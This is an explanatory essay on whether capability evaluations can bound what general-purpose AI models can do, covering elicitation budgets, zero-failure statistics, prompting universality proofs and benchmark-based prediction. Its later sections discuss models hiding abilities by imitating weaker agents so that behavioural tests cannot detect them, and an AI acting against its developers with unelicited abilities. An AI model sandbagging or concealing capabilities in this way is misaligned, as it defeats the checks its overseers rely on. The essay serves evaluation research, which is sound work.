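# Can tests of intended uses show the limits of what a general-purpose AI model can do?

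## Intended uses, general-purpose models and what a bound would be

A general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many distinct tasks and that companies can build into many products, unlike a model trained for a single task. Large language models, which take in and generate text, are the best-known examples. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers test these models before and after release. They cannot test everything, so they usually pick the tasks customers will pay for and a smaller number of tasks where misuse would do serious harm.

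People use test results to claim either that a model can do at least as much as the test showed, or that it can do no more and so could not help anyone cause great harm. The second claim matters in decisions about release but is hard to support. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the research on general-purpose AI, reports that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons.

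### Products with one function

For a product with a single function, tests of the intended use can show most of the limits of what it can do. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. It is clear that the algorithm should flag patients who have the disease, and only those patients, in the population where doctors will use it. Testers can therefore choose fitting measures, such as precision (the share of flagged patients who are really ill) and recall (the share of ill patients whom the algorithm flags). They also know to avoid overall accuracy, because if one patient in a thousand is ill, an algorithm that never flags anybody is right 99.9% of the time.

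Such a test reveals most of what there is to learn about the detector, which takes one kind of input, such as a scan, and returns one number. A user cannot ask it for anything else or get it to find more in the scan by rephrasing a request. Unfamiliar conditions, such as a new scanner or a different group of patients, will mostly make it do worse than it did in the test. The surprises a tester has to worry about are failures at the advertised job, and a larger, more representative sample will reveal most of them.

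The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies similar reasoning. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as the provider describes them in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines "performance" as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose", so a system's ability to do something its provider never mentioned does not count as performance. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which includes uses outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, but not uses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

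The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without referring to an intended purpose. The model must display "significant generality", be competent at many different tasks however its provider brings it to market, and be something others can build into their own products. The Act ties the special risks of these models to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. An edition of *Article 3* that marks later amendments has the same wording for all of these terms. So the legal question for a general-purpose model shifts from what the provider intends to what the model can do, which somebody has to establish.

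Testing changed in the same way. As Jo and Wilson point out, testers now mostly assess general models with broad benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule), in which a single question may draw on factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning. The score stands in for a notion of capability that people rarely define. Unfamiliar conditions can also improve a general model's results, because a user may find an instruction or a tool that makes the model perform better than it did in testing.

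### Capability, performance and propensity

A model's capability is what it would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, whether or not it does so by default. Its performance, as researchers use the word, is what it did on a particular test under particular conditions. The word has a different meaning in the Act. Propensity is what a model tends to do when it has the choice.

Linguists and psychologists also distinguish capability from performance, using Noam Chomsky's terms "competence" and "performance". In an example from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives a similar example for language models, which can fail questions about the letters in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and the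 word may arrive as three of them, so the model has no direct access to the individual letters and a wrong answer is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Evaluators often overlook this distinction, and according to *Representation in large language models* (2025), they treat good benchmark results as sufficient for competence and bad ones as a sign that it is missing.

Propensity can produce failures that look like inability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes a system that assigns staff to tasks. It finds the best allocation when the employees' age and gender play no part, but when they do, a bias about age or gender spoils its assignments. An evaluator who saw only the spoiled assignments might conclude that the system cannot assign staff well.

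They put the difference into a formula. For capabilities they use a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's capability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success falls off once difficulty exceeds capability, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. More capability never lowers the probability of success. For propensities they multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when the tendency is neither too weak nor too strong. Say a system has a mild preference for red and must pick the pot that holds more money. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, the preference is enough to make it fail. With $200 in the blue pot it succeeds, though its ability to compare two sums is the same. Across six families of language models, Romero-Alvarado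 and colleagues predicted success better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. They made their propensity questions easy so that the models' ability would not limit their success. The experiments therefore show that tendencies cause failures, but not how often they do so on hard tasks.

Jo and Wilson write out what a single test result contains:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

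The observed score φ on question i is the model's capability θ on that question, plus a shift s from the question's phrasing, a shift r from settings such as the amount of randomness in the output, a shift g from the surrounding context, and random noise ε. Asking more questions averages out the noise, but it does not remove r or g if every question ran under the same settings and in the same context. A test that held the model well below its best would still do so with more questions.

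### What it means to say that a model can do something

The definition of capability above depends on "suitable conditions", which take some work to define. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from a view they think most practitioners hold. On this view, a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably does X across a range of test questions. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the settings under which the model runs.

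They object that a model may succeed by accident. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. A similar problem arises when a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark.

So Harding and Sharadin add a condition. A model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of that output is that it was directed at X. Put crudely, the model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They judge "trying" by behaviour, without attributing a will to the model. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that does not. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer changes when 23 becomes 24,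 and stays at 57 when the question is reworded as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?". The model instructed to output 57 fails this test because its answer is still 57 when 23 becomes 24.

They concede that the test has limits. In a task like translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there are almost no changes under which the output should stay the same. Testers also cannot use behaviour to distinguish two abilities that produce the same output for every input. In such cases, they may have to examine the model's internal computation.

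Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, refusals don't help to set a ceiling on what a model can do, because the tester discards outputs that were not attempts and judges success on the rest. If a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 dangerous requests, the evidence about its abilities lies in the remaining ten. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences, the usual way of teaching a model to refuse, leaves most abilities intact and lowers the rate at which the model attempts harmful tasks. A hard case for this account is a model trained so thoroughly that no prompt gets it to make an attempt. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability, but the analysis seems to imply that it is still there. To fix this, Harding and Sharadin suggest counting only the actions that are practically available to the model, and measuring availability by how probable the corresponding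 outputs are.

Because of the word "some" in the definition, inability is harder to show than ability. A tester can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions in which it succeeds, but showing that it lacks the ability requires ruling out every such set, and some researchers argue that no amount of testing could do that. Harding and Sharadin's notion of capability differs here from the one in Jo and Wilson's worked examples, where the shifts from phrasing average out to zero over the natural ways of asking a question. A company wants to know that kind of average for its ordinary customers, while someone looking for the one prompt that works cares about the best case.

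A claim about a model also differs from a claim about the people using it. Harding and Sharadin separate "this model can create malware" from "inexperienced programmers can create malware using this model", and note that the second may be true even if the first is false. The reverse is also possible, if a model gives correct instructions that a novice cannot follow or cannot tell from wrong ones. Misuse potential is the harm that a stated group of people could do with a model's help, so a claim about it is a claim about what users can do. Harding and Sharadin leave the relation between the two kinds of claim to other work.

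### The model and the system

Sources draw the boundary of "the model" differently. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Harding and Sharadin define a language model narrowly, as the mathematical function, fixed by its architecture and its weights (the numbers set by training), that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. They treat hidden instructions, filters and tools as background conditions. *AI Safety* (2026) uses a wider unit, in which the thing being assured may be an agent together with its guardrails and its scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task). Either boundary is acceptable as long as testers draw conclusions only about the unit they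 tested.

Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it, though no real filter is that good. The combined system cannot produce the harmful output, but the model still can, because the filter only masks the ability. A bound on the filtered system therefore holds only for people who can reach the model solely through that filter. It does not cover a second company that licenses the same model and installs a weaker filter, or anyone once the developer publishes the weights. Tools, by contrast, add to what the system can do. The model alone is a function that only scores tokens, and it needs a scaffold to turn those tokens into a sent email or a running program.

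On Harding and Sharadin's account, fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's weights, produces a new model. The sentence "this model cannot do X" could then stay true even as someone spent a small sum turning the model into one that can. They allow that if very little computation is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Which of the two models has the ability hardly matters for judging harm, so a claimed limit has to state whether further training counts.

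### A support chatbot and a thousand tickets

Suppose a broadband company licenses a general-purpose language model from its developer and builds a support chatbot on it. The company adds hidden instructions, access to its help pages and a filter. Before launch, it tests the chatbot on 1,000 past customer tickets, and reviewers judge 940 of the answers correct.

This is good evidence for a lower bound, a level that the capability at least reaches. If the tickets are a random sample, the sampling error is about one and a half percentage points either way, and the company can say with some confidence that the chatbot resolves at least 92% of tickets like these. But if the model memorised the answers from public help pages during training, the score is weak evidence that it can solve new problems, though that may not matter to the company while customers keep asking the old questions. Bengio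 and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do worse in real conditions than in controlled tests, so the chatbot may resolve fewer than 92% of tickets if customers start writing about different things.

An upper bound is a level that the capability does not exceed, and 94% is not one, even for support tickets. Suppose the reviewers recheck the 60 failures. In 25, the chatbot could not open the account data it needed to answer the customer's question. In 20, the filter had blocked a harmless answer. The model itself was wrong in only the remaining 15, and it might have got some of those right with more time to work through the problem.

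Now suppose that none of the 1,000 answers contained anything dangerous. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent tickets is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds roughly 0.3%. The company can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such tickets will get a dangerous answer. This is a useful upper bound, although at a million tickets a year it allows up to 3,000 dangerous answers. But it applies only to how often ordinary customers will receive something harmful by accident, not to what the model could produce for someone who wanted harmful output. Three gaps separate the score from an upper bound on what the model could produce for such a person.

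First, the tests leave out many tasks. The tickets concern bills and routers, but the underlying model may also write software, draft persuasive letters and explain chemistry. The company could add tests, but it could never test every task, and some tasks are too dangerous, slow or expensive to test directly. For those, a tester uses a proxy task, which stands in for the real one. For example, to learn whether the chatbot's model could help someone trick customers out of their passwords, the company might have it write deceptive messages to employees who had agreed to take part. The result bears on the real task only as far as the two are alike, and employees who know that a test is under way may be harder or easier to fool than customers.

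The company also did almost no elicitation, which means getting a model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, more computation or further training. It was testing the product as customers would use it, so the chatbot answered each ticket once, with the same instructions, settings and tools. In Jo and Wilson's formula, the terms for settings and context stayed at the company's chosen values for all 1,000 tickets. Experiments are needed to find how far the best performance can exceed the default.

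The remaining gap is that the tickets don't represent every kind of user. The people who wrote them wanted a refund or a working connection. None of them spent a week rephrasing a request, split a forbidden task into harmless parts, or used expert knowledge to correct the model's mistakes. Adding tickets from the same archive would only add more users of the same kind.

Limiting customers to a fixed menu of queries would narrow all three gaps at once. Harding and Sharadin mention customer-service systems that work this way, turning each chosen query into a prompt the user doesn't see. If the broadband company offered 40 such queries and no free text, it could run each of them many times, and the results would come close to an upper bound on what customers could get out of the chatbot. The product would then be something like the disease detector. The bound would apply only to that system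 and its customers, and the developer would go on selling the same model to others without the menu.

### What a useful bound has to state

"The model cannot help people steal passwords" is too vague to check. A tester could make it checkable by claiming, with 90% confidence, that until the end of next March, adults without training in programming will produce a working password-stealing program in no more than 5% of attempts if they work alone for up to 40 hours through the public chat window and spend up to $500.

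Success in this task means producing a program that works, not just text that looks like one. The criterion also includes how often the model must succeed. Harding and Sharadin observe that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern.

The hours, the money and the chat window make up the elicitation budget, which is the money, computation, skill, time and special assets available for getting performance out of the model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list what evaluators should record about elicitation: the version of the system and whether it has been fine-tuned, the means of access, the settings, the tools, the limits on tokens or queries, and the hardware. Such a record shows what resources the testers used, but a bound must also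 state the largest elicitation budget for which it holds.

The people using the model need a separate description, because different people get different results from the same 40 hours. A bound for novices therefore does not carry over to professional programmers. Carro and colleagues' framework does not supply this description, because it leaves out evaluations that measure how AI assistance affects people once a system is in real use.

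The period matters because the best that people can get from a model changes after the test. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change to a system that its provider's initial assessment did not foresee and that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. A ceiling can stop holding even if the weights don't change. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains have come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computation at the time of use. Users can apply some of these methods to a model already on the market.

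Finally, the stated confidence has to cover more than sampling error. The calculation behind the chatbot's 0.3% figure assumes that future tickets resemble past ones. It does not account for the possibility that some prompt, tool or user would get much better performance than anything in the test, and running the same 1,000 tickets again will not reduce that uncertainty.

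## Formal arguments: why failing a test does not prove inability

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, and that more thorough testing of the current kind will not change this. They argue that a company that finds no dangerous ability in its model therefore cannot conclude that the model has none. This affects safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. They often rest on the assumption that if a model did not show an ability in testing, it probably cannot cause harm with it.

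### Barnett and Thiergart's premises

Barnett and Thiergart start from the premise that one success proves an ability. If a model finds a working attack on a piece of software, it can find such attacks at least under those conditions, and later failures do not change that. The success has to be genuine. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, a correct answer of 57 does not show that the model can add. Barnett and Thiergart also note that a model that scores 60% on questions from a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from the set.

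The next premise is that a failed test shows only that the elicitation methods the testers tried did not work. Someone else might succeed with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is GPT-4 Turbo. In the original run of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several attempts, so the original result understated its ability by a factor of at least 14. Models can also learn from examples in a prompt, so a model with only part of a dangerous skill might acquire the rest while someone is using it.

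The last premise is that no principled method exists for telling whether elicitation is optimal. The argument needs this premise because, with such a method, testers could improve their elicitation until it was optimal and report the resulting score as the model's ceiling. Suppose successive teams raise a model's score from 10% to 14%, then to 15%, and then get 15% again. The model may have reached its limit, or the teams may have run out of ideas, and the scores would look the same either way. Testers could settle the matter for a very simple system by trying every possible input, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, which is too many to test.

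These premises support the conclusion that failing a test does not prove inability. The conclusion applies to what Barnett and Thiergart call the current paradigm, in which testers judge capability from observed behaviour. It leaves open whether other evidence, such as an examination of a model's internal computation, could better establish inability.

Barnett and Thiergart also claim that failure is not strong evidence of inability on its own, which is a separate point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint, offers a way to calculate how strong it is. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure draws harmful output from a model of elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it does so from a model of acceptable risk. If the procedure finds nothing, the odds that the model is the riskier kind change by this factor:

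(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

In one of Kaur's illustrations, q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, so a single clean result cuts the odds that the model has the ability to a ninth. If both are 0.9, a clean result changes nothing, since the procedure is equally likely to fail whether or not the model has the ability. A clean result can therefore be strong evidence of inability, provided that the testers know q₁, the rate at which their procedure succeeds on models that have the ability. They can learn this only from models whose abilities they already know, such as those that researchers have trained to hide a skill. Otherwise they have to guess q₁, and a guess of 0.9 makes the same clean result look far more reassuring than a guess of 0.2.

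### Reachable capability

So far the argument does not specify who is eliciting or with what resources. A definition of reachable capability can add this:

C(M, B) = the maximum of S(M, e) over all elicitation procedures e that cost at most B

M is the model and B is the elicitation budget. S(M, e) is the average score M would get on a stated task if someone ran procedure e a very large number of times. A procedure includes the prompt, settings, tools, scaffold, number of attempts and any further training.

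Suppose only three procedures existed for some task. A plain prompt costs $10 and scores 12%, a scaffold costs $2,000 and scores 35%, and fine-tuning costs $50,000 and scores 60%. Reachable capability is 12% for someone with $100, 35% for someone with $5,000 and 60% for someone with $100,000. A tester who has $5,000 but thinks only of the plain prompt will report 12%. The elicitation gap is the 23-point difference between that result and the 35% she could have reached.

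Her result is still a valid lower bound on C(M, B), because C(M, B) is the maximum score over a set of procedures that includes the one she used. A larger budget cannot reduce this maximum, because every procedure that fit the smaller budget also fits the larger one. To establish an upper bound, she would have to show that every procedure within the budget scores below some level, including procedures that nobody has invented yet.

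Sampling error complicates the lower bound slightly. If a model solves 8 of 10 tasks, its true average under that procedure could be as low as 49% at 95% confidence. Testers who try 50 prompts on the same ten tasks and report the best score will exaggerate further, because the best prompt probably scored well partly by luck. They can correct this by running that prompt again on new tasks.

Budgets can also differ in kind. A developer can change the model's weights and test a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A member of the public may have only a chat window but years to use it, so neither budget includes everything in the other. The developer's score therefore does not prove what the public could achieve through the chat window. The public might not match a high score from the helpful-only model, and might exceed a low score from two weeks of testing.

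### If evaluators are better than attackers

Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators could in principle assess the misuse risk of an existing model if they outperformed potential attackers at finding and exploiting every route to harm. The evaluators would only need to score at least as high as C(M, B), the model's reachable capability at the attackers' budget B, rather than find the model's maximum. They could then use their own best score as a ceiling on what the attackers could do.

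This concession weakens the conclusion considerably, because a decision about release usually depends on what certain people could do with certain resources, and the concession allows a bound on that. A bound that holds for any budget remains impossible. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations very probably miss important routes to harm or elicit too little, but that is an empirical judgement about testing practice in 2024, and better practice could overturn it.

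Evaluators have some advantages over attackers because they can use helpful-only models and fine-tune a model for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these advantages mostly disappear if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but perhaps not states, whose abilities are hard to assess because the information is classified.

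Evaluators can have more resources than attackers and still have worse ideas. The evaluators are usually one team working for a few weeks, while the attackers may be thousands of people working for years with methods that appeared after the test. The evaluators have to match the best of them. A developer could check whether the evaluators are ahead by paying independent teams to try to beat their score with the attackers' budget. If several good teams failed, that would be some evidence that the evaluators are ahead, but the check would need repeating whenever methods improved.

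The concession covers only human misuse. Barnett and Thiergart argue that an AI system acting on its own, against its developers' wishes, might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. A comparison between two groups of people cannot show the limits of those abilities.

### The universality of prompting

Without a budget, the claim that a model cannot do X means that no possible prompt, however long or contrived, would make the model do X. Several mathematical results suggest that, for idealised models, this claim is false for any X.

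In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) kept the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, fixed and changed only a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the user's input. They proved that a single attention head, the component that combines information from different positions in the input, can approximate any continuous function to any precision given the right prefix. To approximate any function from sequences to sequences, they needed a transformer whose number of layers grows in proportion to the sequence's length.

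The construction works much like a lookup table. Each vector in the prefix stores a point and the target function's value there. The attention head compares the input with the stored points, gives the nearest ones the most weight, and outputs a weighted average of the stored values. A longer prefix holds more points and so gives a closer approximation.

The prefix may have to be enormous. Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, gives a length that is enough to keep the error below ε. It grows in proportion to

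ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²)

where m is the dimension of the sphere on which the inputs lie, and is at least 8. For m = 8 the exponent is −378, so halving the permitted error multiplies the guaranteed length by 2³⁷⁸, which is more than 10¹¹³. A much shorter prefix might also work, but the proof does not promise one.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a related result for prompts made of ordinary discrete tokens. They constructed one transformer of fixed size that can compute anything a computer can, given a suitable prompt. The prompt contains a program in a simple machine language, and the transformer executes it, writing down each step. If a conventional machine takes t steps, the transformer takes on the order of t log t.

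These proofs make strong assumptions. Petrov and co-authors chose the weights to make the construction work, whereas real weights come from training. Petrov calls it an open question whether models trained on internet data have the same property. His proofs also ignore rounding errors and leave out some standard parts of a transformer, such as the layers that rescale its internal signals. Qiu and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention and as many written steps as the computation requires.

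In at least one setting, the weights do not need to be specially chosen. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions. The prompt again consists of vectors rather than words, and its length depends on the precision. For functions as smooth as the theorem allows, on a ten-dimensional domain, halving the error bound takes about 64 times as many prompt vectors.

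In all of these constructions, the prompt supplies the skill, so the theorem is no reason to call an untrained network dangerous. Someone must already know the function's values to write Petrov and co-authors' prefix, and must already have the program to write Qiu and colleagues' prompt. Similarly, a user who pastes a finished password-stealing program into a chat and asks for a copy gets a dangerous output but gains nothing from the model. The elicitation budget therefore has to include the knowledge the user brings.

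A claim of inability that sets no limit on effort is therefore false for these idealised models and cannot distinguish a dangerous model from random numbers. Real models accept prompts of limited length and round their arithmetic, so the claim could be true of a real model, but no one could try enough prompts to check. Most people who say that a model cannot do something probably mean that it cannot be made to do it with a reasonable amount of effort.

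The kind of access matters as well as the amount of effort. Petrov proved that a prefix cannot change how an attention layer divides its attention among the parts of the user's input, though it can shift the layer's output. In one experiment, a small pretrained transformer reached 92% accuracy on a new counting task when fine-tuned with a few added weights, but stayed at 0% when given a prefix with the same number of adjustable values. Small models on artificial tasks may not represent large ones, but the result shows why a limit on what people can get from a model by prompting may not hold for people who can fine-tune it.

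### What zero successes can show

Even for a single procedure, a run of failures does not show that the success rate is zero. The calculation behind the support chatbot's 0.3% figure extends to any number of trials. After n independent trials with no success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
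|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Kaur traces this calculation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Engineers use the same mathematics to show that equipment is reliable, often with few runs because each one is expensive. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a system's settings after seeing the results can make such an assessment too optimistic. The same problem can arise when a developer tries several set-ups and reports the one with no dangerous outputs.

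A low success rate per attempt may not protect against someone who can keep trying. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester who ran 299 trials on that model would see no success 74% of the time. She could then truthfully report a success rate below 1%, even though the persistent user would be more likely than not to succeed. Extra attempts help him most when he can easily recognise a success, for example by running a program to see whether it works, and much less when he cannot tell a correct answer from 999 wrong ones.

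The tester therefore needs many more trials than the attacker. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, she needs about 58,400 trials without a success, or roughly 58 for each of the attacker's attempts.

Testing several capabilities again raises the number of trials needed. If a developer tests 20 capabilities and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the risk of at least one false reassurance can be far above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, which leaves 0.25% for each. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 597 trials per capability instead of 299, or 11,940 in total.

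In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat claims of inability as statistical tests of this kind. The developer names a threshold, such as 1%, and has to show that the true success rate is below it. According to their abstract, a version that checks the results as they come in needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. They also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. An underpowered test has too few trials to show reliably that a rate is below the threshold when it is. The abstract does not name the evaluations or give their sample sizes, so it does not show how common or severe the problem is.

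Allowing a few successes can make a test more powerful. With a 1% threshold and no successes allowed, a model whose true rate is 0.1% would fail the 299-trial test about a quarter of the time, because it would succeed at least once. If the tester plans 473 trials from the start, she can accept one success and still have 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and the same model will fail less often.

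Kaur considers the harder task of distinguishing a given rate of harm from half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, a clean result (no harmful responses) cuts the odds of a 1% rate, as against 0.5%, to about a fourteenth of what they were. For 0.1% against 0.05%, it only multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is almost no evidence. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur does not claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, since the true rates are largely unmeasured.

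All of these calculations require independent trials, which published results often do not report. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines reports selected because developers found zero or almost zero successes. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed on each, and a report on Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. Because of how it selected reports, the preprint cannot show how often developers report results this way, but it shows that two reports of zero successes may mean different things.

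Suppose a model fails all 30 attempts at each of 10 tasks. The 300 attempts are not independent trials, because attempts at the same task share whatever makes it hard. If the tasks are a random sample of some larger set, the tester has ten trials of whether a task is solvable within 30 attempts. As the table shows, up to 26% of the tasks in the larger set could still be solvable.

### Limits that hold only for the tested set-up

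Suppose a tester does everything right and runs 29,956 independent trials without a success. She has a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.01% on S(M, e₀), the model's average score under the procedure she used. She has no upper limit on C(M, B), because another procedure within the budget B may score higher. Like the chatbot's 0.3%, her limit holds only for the kind of prompts, the scaffold and the settings she tested.

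Statistical sampling also gives a poor idea of what a deliberate search can find. Suppose that one prompt in ten million makes a model help with a dangerous task, and that it works every time. A tester who draws 29,956 prompts at random has about a 0.3% chance of including one that works. An attacker can instead start from prompts that almost work, change them step by step, and share one that succeeds. Anyone who has that prompt then succeeds every time, even though the tester's upper bound of 0.01% is still correct for prompts drawn at random.

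Kaur makes a similar point about harm rates, which depend on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule and the sampling method as well as the model. On this account, a procedure that distinguishes well between risky and acceptable models is more useful than a longer list of prompts. One run of the illustrative campaign with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 0.1%. But to get this benefit, a tester needs good estimates of both probabilities, which again requires knowing how well the elicitation works.

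### What an evaluator cannot see

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shifts the focus from how much effort goes into elicitation to the evaluator's own limits. It is a single-author preprint from October 2026, and its central results are proofs about idealised agents. Mahran describes each agent by the inputs it can tell apart. An agent must give the same reply to any two inputs it cannot tell apart.

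In his worked example, each solution to a problem has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge reads only the final answers, so it can distinguish only ten groups of solutions. It sends a solution to a model and accepts any reply with the same final answer.

Suppose a judge gives three models solutions to problems and checks whether each reply has the same final answer as the solution. The first model reads both the reasoning and the final answer, but always replies with valid reasoning and the same final answer. The second can read only the final answer but gives exactly the same replies, so the judge cannot tell which of the two notices flawed reasoning. The third misreads every 8 as a 3, so it gives the same reply to two solutions that are identical except that one ends in 3 and the other in 8. That reply can match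 at most one of them, so the model fails at least once if the judge tries both. The judge can therefore detect the third model's weakness but not the first model's extra ability to read reasoning.

Mahran proves this in general. An examinee that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can imitate a weaker agent whose replies depend only on those distinctions. If the imitation is exact, no evaluator that relies on behaviour alone can detect it. A second judge that reads the reasoning would help a cooperative model prove that it can tell valid from flawed reasoning. But if the model instead always replied with valid reasoning, it would fail on all the flawed solutions, exactly as the model that reads only answers would, and the two judges still couldn't tell hidden ability from real weakness.

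This proof differs from Barnett and Thiergart's argument, in which more skilful elicitation might always reveal more. If the imitation is exact on every prompt, better prompting reveals nothing. The proof doesn't cover fine-tuning, which produces a different model, but experiments with deliberately hidden abilities have examined how often fine-tuning reveals them.

The theory is about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. A program that copies its input can distinguish every solution from every other and pass the judge's test without being able to solve anything. So even if a model can tell apart inputs that its evaluator cannot, it may not have a dangerous skill. Mahran's theorems establish that imitation is possible, but not that any existing model can or will do it. The model would need information about how the weaker agent behaves and the ability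 to compute the same replies. The proofs also assume exact distinctions and no memory between questions, but real models are noisier.

A failed test can show some limits on what a model can do if the model cooperates. Mahran defines cooperation as knowing what the evaluator can distinguish and passing whenever able to. If a cooperating model fails, it confuses two inputs that the evaluator can tell apart, so it cannot do any task that requires different answers to them. Mahran concludes that a safety case must assume cooperation if it infers inability from behaviour alone. Even then, the limit applies only to the model as tested, because fine-tuning may produce a model that can tell the two inputs apart.

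## Prediction studies: what scores on tested tasks say about untested ones

Test results can make it more or less likely that a model lacks an ability, but they can't prove it. A tester who has scored a model on many tasks may be able to estimate how it would do on others.

Scores on tested tasks can predict scores on untested ones because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 configurations of recent models, each a model at one setting, such as a level of reasoning effort. One leaderboard scored them all on the same twelve benchmarks, which ranged from academic knowledge and scientific coding to multi-step work with tools. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79.

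These correlations are the best argument for testing only a sample of tasks. Because abilities rise together, a few well-chosen tests can replace many. If abilities were independent, a model's results in mathematics and programming would not help predict how well it does in chemistry.

### From a table of scores to a prediction

The method starts with a table of each model's score on each benchmark. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses a table of 77 models from 21 families, scored on standard benchmarks for knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. It reduces the table to a few common factors, which are weighted combinations of the scores that reproduce most of the differences between models. The first factor was roughly an average of all the scores and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation.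 Three factors together accounted for about 97%.

The last step links the factors to a task outside the table. With three factors, the equation is:

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

E is a model's error rate on the new task, and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are its scores on the factors. The function σ⁻¹ stretches the range between 0 and 1 so that a straight line can fit it. Researchers estimate α and the β values from models that have already done the task, and can then predict the error rate of a model that has not.

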